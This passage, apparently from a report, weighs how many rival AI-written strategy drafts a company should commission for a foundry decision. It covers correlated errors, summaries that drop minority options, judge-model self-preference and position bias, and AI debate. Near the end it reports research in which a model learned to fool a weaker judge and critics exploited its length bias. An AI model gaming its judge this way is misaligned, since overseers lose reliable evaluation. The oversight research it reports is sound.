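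The results were similar in both. People with a second opinion followed the AI system less often when it was wrong, but also less often when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer when the two opinions often conflicted. A second opinion that disagreed with the AI system made people less willing to follow it, whether or not the disagreement had merit.

In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once became less likely to accept bad advice without rejecting more good advice. But this happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI system.

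A company could commission a second draft only when executives doubt the first. That would save time, and it might work when a cost estimate looks wrong. It would do little when the first draft leaves out an option, because executives are unlikely to notice the omission.

### One adviser, three or five

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested larger panels on 348 people recruited online. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, read advice and short explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases, and the participants' first answers were right in 64%.

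People did better with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On income, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On dating, the median was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five advisers did not significantly beat one on any task. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain. The dating result is less impressive because copying the same adviser every time would have scored 70%.

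Agreement among the advisers strongly affected what people did when their first answer differed from the panel's. The table gives the averages for panels of three.

| What the participant did | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer when all three advisers were wrong | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer when two of the three were wrong | 60% | 75% | 65% |
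| Switched to the correct answer when all three were right | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to the correct answer when two of the three were right | 46% | 31% | 37% |

One dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also more likely to keep a wrong one. In the foundry case, one draft recommending a sale could give a doubtful executive the confidence to resist two drafts that favour automation. It could do so just as easily if it were bad and the other two were good.

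Panels of five were least useful when they split three to two. In those cases, accuracy did not improve significantly on any of the three tasks, and people became less confident on two of them. Four-to-one splits improved accuracy on all three tasks.

Confusion could explain some of this. If advisers are equally accurate and independent, a three-to-two split is as informative as a two-to-one split, because the two extra votes cancel out. Yet people improved after two-to-one splits but not after three-to-two splits. However, the advisers were not independent, and the cases that divided five of them three to two may have been harder.

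Applying these numbers to executives is risky. The participants were crowdworkers who earned $5.50 for about 50 minutes, and each question had only two possible answers. The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. GPT-4o wrote up their reasons. All the trees for a given task were built from the same 500 training cases. Nobody had to think of a missing option, and no adviser had an interest in the outcome. Executives have more time and more at stake, but three strategy papers are much harder to compare than three short explanations. The effect of a lone dissenter seems more likely to carry over than the finding that three advisers is the best number.

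### Reliable panels that look divided

Reliable drafters can disagree, so executives may be wrong to take disagreement as a sign of unreliability. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows why. Condorcet's theorem, from 1785, concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers. If the members are independent and each is right more than half the time, then as the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right, but it also becomes almost certain that some members will disagree.

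Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisers take each side. A lone dissenter does not count, since even good advisers make occasional mistakes. Visible division therefore requires at least four advisers. If each of *n* advisers is right with probability *p*, and *q* is 1 − *p*, its probability is

1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹(*np* + *q*) − *p*ⁿ⁻¹(*nq* + *p*)

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one adviser is right, and the second is the chance that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel looks divided on about 61% of questions.

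If each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below that accuracy, a split eventually becomes more likely as advisers are added. This first happens with 6 advisers if each is right 60% of the time, with 14 at 70% and with 32 at 75%. The threshold is 80% because each additional adviser shrinks the chance of a wrong majority by a factor of roughly √(4*pq*) and the chance of near-unanimity by a factor of roughly *p*, where *p* is the chance that an adviser is right and *q* the chance that it is wrong. The two factors are equal when *p* = 4*q*.

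Even below 80%, each further pair of independent advisers makes the majority more reliable, so the boundary is not a target for a company to meet, and the crossover sizes do not determine when it should stop adding advisers. The boundary also depends on all questions being equally hard, which they rarely are in a strategy paper.

Three drafters can never be visibly divided in this sense, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary disagreement. If three independent drafters are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority answer is right 90% of the time, but they disagree on 48% of questions. If they are each right 90% of the time and the foundry decision depends on ten such questions, there is a 96% chance that they disagree on at least one. Executives should expect good drafts to conflict somewhere, and it would help to tell them so before they start reading.

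People who put rival drafts to a vote should pay attention to how close it is, and it is reasonable to be somewhat less confident after a close one. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

Shared errors make agreement less reassuring. In the same 14-adviser example, independent advisers would all be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated advisers with substantially correlated errors, this happened about once in 66 questions. The panel also looked divided on 63% of questions instead of 95%. A company whose drafters rarely disagree should therefore suspect that they share a source before concluding that it chose them well.

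### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating opinions that share a source as if they were independent. For example, two drafts might both put the clean-up at €5 million because they used the same old survey. Executives who feel twice as sure of the figure because the drafts agree are making this mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI systems that graded other models' answers and found that a unanimous verdict from ten of them was worth only about 3.5 independent verdicts.

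A second draft can make a decision worse even if it contains some new and accurate information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* for a person who has some information and receives one AI recommendation. The same algebra applies when executives have read one draft and receive another.

The executives want to estimate a number, such as the cost of overruns. Call the precision of their prior knowledge *τ*₀, that of the first draft *τ*₁ and that of the second *τ*₂. (Precision is one divided by the average squared error, so a more precise source makes smaller errors.) Let *λ* be the share of the second draft's evidence that the first draft already used, and let *T* be the sum of the three precisions. If the executives treat the drafts as independent, their average squared error is

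1/*T* + 2*λτ*₂/*T*²

Without the second draft it would be 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*₁). Comparing the two shows that the second draft makes the estimate worse when *λ* is more than 1/2 and

*τ*₂ < (2*λ* − 1)(*τ*₀ + *τ*₁)

A second draft does harm if most of its evidence is old and it is not precise enough to make up for that. If less than half of its evidence is old, the draft always helps, even when executives ignore the overlap.

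Suppose the executives' prior knowledge and the first draft are equally precise, and together leave a typical error of €10 million. The second draft is half as precise as the first.

| Second draft's evidence already in the first | Typical error if executives ignore the overlap | Typical error if they allow for it | Error they expect if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €8.9 million | €8.9 million | €8.9 million |
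| 50% | €9.8 million | €9.7 million | €8.9 million |
| 80% | €10.3 million | €9.9 million | €8.9 million |
| 100% | €10.6 million | €10.0 million | €8.9 million |

The estimate gets only slightly worse, but the executives' false confidence may matter more. At 80% overlap, they think their typical error has fallen to €8.9 million when it has risen to €10.3 million, so they might set aside too little money for overruns. At that level of overlap, the second draft would have to be at least 20% more precise than the first to help.

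There is good evidence that people make this mistake. Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann in which participants systematically neglected correlation between sources. They also cite a study in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances. A committee may not do much better than one person. In *Too Good to Be True*, participants received evidence that could be correlated, so too much agreement was a warning. They did poorly, and groups were about as inaccurate as individuals.

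Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from old. The first suggestion is difficult for a company that uses blind drafting, because the second drafter has no access to the first draft. But if every draft cites its sources, staff can separate the new information from the old.

The model covers estimates of a single number. Overlapping drafts may still be good at finding options, because a sale that appears in only one draft is new information however much else the drafts share.

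### How many drafts to commission

A simple formula can show how quickly the value of additional drafts declines. Suppose each draft recommends one plan, and the plans' values are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ* and pairwise correlation *ρ*. Each value then has a part that all the drafts share and a part particular to one draft. Only the second part, which has standard deviation *σ*√(1 − *ρ*), affects which draft is best.

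If the executives could always identify the best of *n* drafts, they would gain this amount multiplied by *m*(*n*), the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. That figure is 0 for one draft, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. Real executives make mistakes, so let *r* be the correlation between how they rate the drafts' differences and what those differences are really worth. The expected gain over a single draft is then

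*rσ*√(1 − *ρ*)*m*(*n*)

The table uses illustrative values of €10 million for *σ* and 0.5 for *r*. Its *ρ* of 0.77 is the average correlation that Spiro found between three models' forecasting errors, which is only a stand-in for the correlation between the values of strategy drafts.

| Additional draft | Extra gain if *ρ* = 0.77 | Extra gain if *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Second | €1.35 million | €2.82 million |
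| Third | €0.68 million | €1.41 million |
| Fourth | €0.44 million | €0.92 million |
| Fifth | €0.32 million | €0.67 million |
| Sixth | €0.25 million | €0.52 million |
| Seventh | €0.20 million | €0.42 million |

If each additional draft costs €0.5 million to judge, the company should stop at three drafts when *ρ* is 0.77 and at six when it is 0. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' rough numerical estimates. At that value of *ρ*, the company should stop at four drafts.

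The cost of €0.5 million per draft is about right if each draft delays the foundry decision by a month. It could be far lower if the drafts arrive together and staff reconcile them quickly. It may also rise with each draft, because each new draft must be compared with all the earlier ones. At €0.25 million per pair, the third draft would cost €0.5 million and the fourth €0.75 million. The company would then still stop at three drafts if *ρ* were 0.77, but would stop at four instead of six if *ρ* were 0.

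The executives' skill matters as much as the drafters' independence. If *r* were 0.25 and *ρ* 0.77, the company should stop at two drafts, and if *r* were 0.1, even a second draft would not be worth €0.5 million. *r* can also be negative, meaning that the most attractive draft tends to be the worst, perhaps because its drafter has hidden the most costs. Each additional draft then makes the expected result worse.

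Executives can't easily improve *r* on rare decisions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people learned how far to rely on an AI assistant only when they found out the right answers. The pump maker will close a foundry once and will never learn what the rejected plans would have earned. It can still check the forecasts in old drafts and show executives each drafter's record before they choose.

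The formula's most important omission is the protection a second draft gives against a biased drafter. The formula assumes that every draft is an honest attempt of the same average quality, and that a drafter's work doesn't depend on whether it has rivals. In the foundry's first paper, uneven costing would have led the executives to automate when closure was worth €10 million more. If the chance of such a slant is one in five, and a second draft would always expose it, that protection alone is worth €2 million, which is more than the €1.35 million in the table.

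The normal distribution also understates how often very good options occur. In the earlier example of shared omissions, a second draft reduces the chance of missing the best option from 20% to about 11%. If the pump maker misses the sale and closes the foundry instead, it is €40 million worse off, so the second draft is worth about €3.6 million and the third about €0.4 million. Both figures assume that executives recognise the sale as the best option once they see it.

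Executives can also combine drafts, for example by taking the sale from one and a more realistic clean-up estimate from another, but the formula only covers choosing one whole draft. For all these reasons, it probably undervalues the second draft and is more useful as a warning against the fifth or sixth.

### Which decisions merit rival drafts

The gain from a second draft is proportional to *σ*, while the cost of judging it depends mostly on the executives' time and the length of the delay. Large decisions therefore benefit most. With *r* at 0.5 and *ρ* at 0.77, a second draft is worth judging if *σ* is more than about 7.4 times the cost of judging it, and a third if *σ* is more than about 15 times that cost. If judging each draft costs €0.5 million, those thresholds are €3.7 million and €7.4 million. For a decision such as choosing a courier for spare parts, *σ* would be far below both.

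Small decisions can add up, though. If the company uses one method to price thousands of spare parts, it would make sense to commission rival drafts of the method and let a single system apply it.

Decisions that are easy to reverse need fewer drafts, because the company can correct a bad choice after seeing how it turns out. The gains estimated for the foundry plans cover ten years. If the company could switch plans after one year at no cost, and the gains came evenly, only about a tenth of the difference between plans would be at stake. The second draft would then add about €0.14 million, which would not justify spending €0.5 million on judging. Closing a foundry is harder to reverse, because its skilled workers will find other jobs and the company would struggle to rehire them.

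The decision must also leave time for comparison. If a furnace failure stopped the pump lines at a cost of €300,000 a day, spending five days comparing two repair plans would cost €1.5 million, more than the €1.35 million the second draft adds in the table. The pump maker could avoid this choice by commissioning rival plans for a furnace failure before one happens, in a quiet month when a week's delay costs almost nothing.

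## Summaries, judge models and rebuttals

If executives have another AI system merge three long drafts into one, what they see again depends on a single system. They will be tempted to do this because the merged paper is shorter and contains no contradictions.

Suppose each of the three foundry drafts contains three options, and the executives ask a fourth system for a two-page summary. The first draft values automation at €50 million, counting ten years of savings but not lost production or overruns. The second values closure at −€5 million over five years, but recommends it anyway because the savings continue after that. The third recommends selling to a competitor.

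| Options in the drafts | What the summary offers |
|---|---|
| Automate the whole foundry; automate only the moulding line; lease the machines | "Modernise", worth €50 million |
| Close within eighteen months; close in stages; sell to a competitor | "Exit", worth −€5 million |
| Cut to one shift; take casting orders from other firms | "Improve operations", with no estimate |
| Sell to the foundry's managers | Nothing |

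The summariser put the sale with the closures because all three would end the company's ownership of a working foundry. It then used the closure figure for the whole group, since two of the three options were closures. To save space, it cut the remark about savings after the fifth year. It dropped the sale to the managers because only one draft had proposed it.

Each of these decisions is defensible, and every sentence in the summary could be true. But the executives now see the same comparison the lone drafter gave them at the start, with automation at €50 million, closure at −€5 million and no separate option to sell. If they choose automation, they gain €15 million instead of €65 million.

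The summary saves very little by comparison. If the six executives each read for one hour instead of ten, the company saves €27,000. That saving isn't worth it if the chance of losing €50 million this way is more than about one in 1,850. If the summary also saved a month of reconciling the drafts, worth €500,000, the break-even chance would still be only about 1%.

### What merged papers leave out

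The main reason to commission competing drafts is to find options that appear in only one of them, but merging the drafts is most likely to lose those options. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer 100 research questions separately. A fourth model organised the three answers to each question into notes, and a second session of that model wrote a final answer from the notes. The researchers then checked the answers against detailed lists of what a good answer should contain.

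The merged answer kept only 51.1% of the points that exactly one of the three answers had covered, even though the instructions had told the note-taking model that agreement among the answers did not make a claim true. Merging in a single step kept 43.7% of such points. Some of the loss may be noise, because an AI system did the grading. The merged answers scored 71.0 on average, compared with 70.5 for the best single model, a difference well within the margin of error.

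*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models' summaries of 3,000 opinions about public questions and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority views. The order of the opinions also affected them. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an earlier study in which summaries of tweets could favour whichever group's tweets came first.

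Checking a summary for false statements would not catch these problems. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes inclusion bias, the systematic omission of some speakers, from hallucination bias, the misrepresentation of speakers' views. The foundry summary has inclusion bias even if every figure in it matches a draft.

Merging can work well when a developer can train a system to do it. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a model trained to combine several attempts at a mathematics problem, including correct steps from failed attempts. The training raised accuracy on one competition from 35% to 50%. But it relied on rewarding correct answers, and nobody has a comparable set of known correct answers for decisions about closing foundries.

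### Microsoft's Council and Critique

On 30 March 2026, Microsoft announced Critique and Council, two ways of combining models in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long reports (*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, gauravanand, 2026).

In Microsoft's Critique, one model plans the research and writes a draft. A second model checks the draft's sources, completeness and evidence, then improves it. *Critique in Researcher* (2026), an entry in Microsoft's product roadmap, assigns the drafting to GPT and the review to Claude. The user receives one report. The reviewer might add a missing option, such as a sale, but it could also weaken an option, and the user would not have the original draft for comparison.

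Council is much closer to commissioning rival drafts. A GPT model and a Claude model answer the same question at the same time, each writing a full report. A judge model (an AI system that compares, ranks or summarises the work of others) then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes alone. Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026) calls this summary a "cover letter". Both reports remain available in full, according to Microsoft's instructions for users.

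An executive who reads only the cover letter is in much the same position as one who reads only the foundry summary. But Council's design is better than a merger because the cover letter is supposed to identify unique contributions, and anyone who doubts it can read the reports. Both models receive the same prompt, so a company that wants to give them different briefs would have to run separate searches.

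Critique scored 7.0 points higher on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, than Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. It beat Researcher using a single model by 3.33 points on breadth and depth, 3.04 on presentation and 2.58 on factual accuracy. Microsoft's announcement gives no score for Council, so these results are evidence for having a second model revise a draft, not for showing people two drafts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the results, and an OpenAI model had written the drafts.

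Both modes began as previews for customers in Microsoft's Frontier programme. Microsoft announced Critique as the default, but by late April it was telling administrators that Critique ran only when a user selected it. In August, Microsoft's *Researcher Council* (2026) moved Council's general release from July to December 2026, and Microsoft made the same change for Critique.

### Which drafts a judge model favours

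A judge model can bias the comparison even if it leaves nothing out. Kim and colleagues, whose measurements of shared errors appeared earlier, also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A judge model that would not have proposed selling the foundry may therefore mark down the one draft that does.

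Using a judge model from another developer may not solve this. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

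Newer models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight did this, by margins ranging from 0.32 places for one Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

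Replacing the detailed marking criteria with a simple request to rank the answers left the bias about the same. Revealing the authors' names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning, which remain when names are removed. An answer twice as long also tended to rank 1.31 places higher. The doctors had not finished their own review, so nobody yet knows which judges came closest to expert opinion.

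In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied older open models as judges of answers other than their own. The judges still favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Those answers also tended to be more predictable to the judges, word by word, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the measured family effect.

The order of the answers was a bigger problem. When the researchers swapped the two answers in a pair, the judges named a different winner 55.4% of the time. Choosing at random would have changed the winner only half the time, which means many judges must have been following the position instead of the content. Replacing a balanced panel with a different mix of judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

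People who write their own drafts face a further disadvantage. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues reported that language models choosing between descriptions of products, research papers and films tended to prefer those written by language models. Ansari and colleagues describe a similar result in a 2026 study of medical answers, where the preference seemed to depend mostly on length and wording. Long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. If the retired castings manager writes two blunt pages about a competitor that is short of furnaces, a judge model might well rank those pages last.

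### Comparing drafts without merging them

The pump maker has several alternatives to a merger. In the table, the reading cost is based on the same six executives, and the editor's cost is based on forty hours at €100 an hour.

| Method | Main cost | Who controls what executives see |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system merges the drafts | Almost nothing | The merging system |
| Full drafts in a common template | €30,000 of reading | The drafters and whoever designs the template |
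| Random order, authors hidden | A little staff time | The drafters |
| A staff member edits the drafts | €4,000 | The editor |
| Judge models take turns | Almost nothing | A different model each time |
| No option dropped without a stated reason | A few hours of checking | The summariser, but omissions are visible |
| Drafters criticise one another | About 900 more words to read | The drafters, who can expose one another's errors |

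A common template makes full drafts easier to compare because every option's costs, benefits and risks are in the same place. It can still favour one kind of plan. For example, a field for the payback period on new investment can be filled in for automation but would be left blank for the sale. The executives should approve the headings before they see any drafts, and include a space for benefits that do not fit under them.

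Randomizing the order of the drafts takes little effort and withholds no information from the executives. Three drafts can appear in six different orders, so each of the six executives can receive a different one, and no draft benefits from always coming first.

The medical study found that hiding the authors does little to make judge models fairer, although *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that author labels can bias them in either direction. Hiding the authors may help more when executives trust one vendor's name. But executives eventually need to know the briefs, which affect how much weight a recommendation deserves. They could rank the drafts and write down their rankings before learning which model wrote each one and from what brief.

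A human editor can call the competitor, notice that a plan would upset the pump lines, and explain an omission to the executives afterwards. The editor also controls the agenda, as the merging system did. An operations director who wants to keep the foundry would be a poor choice, for the same reason they should not write the brief. An editor from another division would have less at stake but might know nothing about castings.

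Rotating judge models prevents one model's preferences from shaping every decision, and it stops drafters from tailoring their work to a particular judge, because they cannot predict which one they will get. It does not help much with a single foundry decision, because whichever model is used has its own bias. For a large decision, the company would do better to use two judges from different developers, preferably ones that supplied none of the drafts. It should run each judge again with the drafts in a different order, and ignore any verdict that changes.

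The most useful addition to a summary is probably a list of every option in the drafts, with a note of whether the summariser kept it, combined it with another or dropped it, and why. The foundry list would have nine lines, including "Sell to a competitor: combined with closure because both end our ownership." An executive reading that line could ask why a buyer's €5 million offer and a €35 million closure bill had become one option.

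Staff can check the list by counting the options in the drafts. They should also check the figures, because a summary can keep all nine options and still compare ten years of savings from one with five years from another. Similarly, a reviewer can check the saved notes in Wu and colleagues' experiment to see whether a detail was lost during note-taking or in the final writing. Executives can use the summary as an index to the drafts only if they have such a list, because otherwise they cannot know what to look up.

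### Rebuttals and the evidence on AI debate

Drafters can also do part of the comparison themselves. Once all the drafts are final, each drafter reads the others and points out the worst mistakes in them. The third drafter might point out that the first left out €20 million for lost production and retraining. The first might reply that the third's sale price is based on a guess about the buyer's order book.

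The closest research is on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the mixed results of early experiments. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, debate helped judges who could not see a text that the debaters had read. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, removed the hidden text and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Executives are between these two cases, because they could open the foundry's files but mostly will not.

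Newer tests with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether specific claims were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AI systems, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single AI adviser.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main comparison, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The gain is large, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

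Both studies made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real drafter is usually trying to give good advice, so the comparison makes debate look better than it would in practice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*. Their AI system was right on 75% of the questions, and the 192 participants knew it was right most of the time. Half of them read arguments for both answers before talking to the system, which gave them no overall advantage. It improved accuracy when the system was wrong, but people who trusted the system would already have been right on most questions.

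The pump maker should therefore expect rebuttals to help mainly when its favourite draft is wrong. They are still worth paying for in a €35 million decision, provided they do not lead the executives to abandon a good plan.

Debate does not reliably make AI judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In most other settings, debate did not help AI judges nearly as much as it helped people. This is a reason to give the rebuttals to the executives instead of having a judge model pick a winner.

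Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when criticism helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. This suggests that criticism helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. Five pairings are too few to establish this, but it is plausible for executives as well as AI judges.

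A single independent critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the pump maker can stop after one round. Stopping there also limits drafters' opportunity to trade concessions once they can read one another's work.

Critics need a word limit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early trials, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer under debate than in training without a critic, where the model soon learned to fool it. However, a critic sometimes needs more room than the limits allow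 to explain a real flaw.

For the foundry, three drafters criticising two drafts each would produce six critiques, totalling at most 900 words under that limit. In all of these experiments the judge had a definite answer to assess, but the best plan for the foundry might not be in any of the drafts. Each drafter should therefore also name any option that all three missed. The executives can then have staff check the criticisms that would change the decision. For example, if the first drafter objects that the third guessed at the buyer's order book, staff will learn more by calling the buyer than by asking the third drafter to reply.
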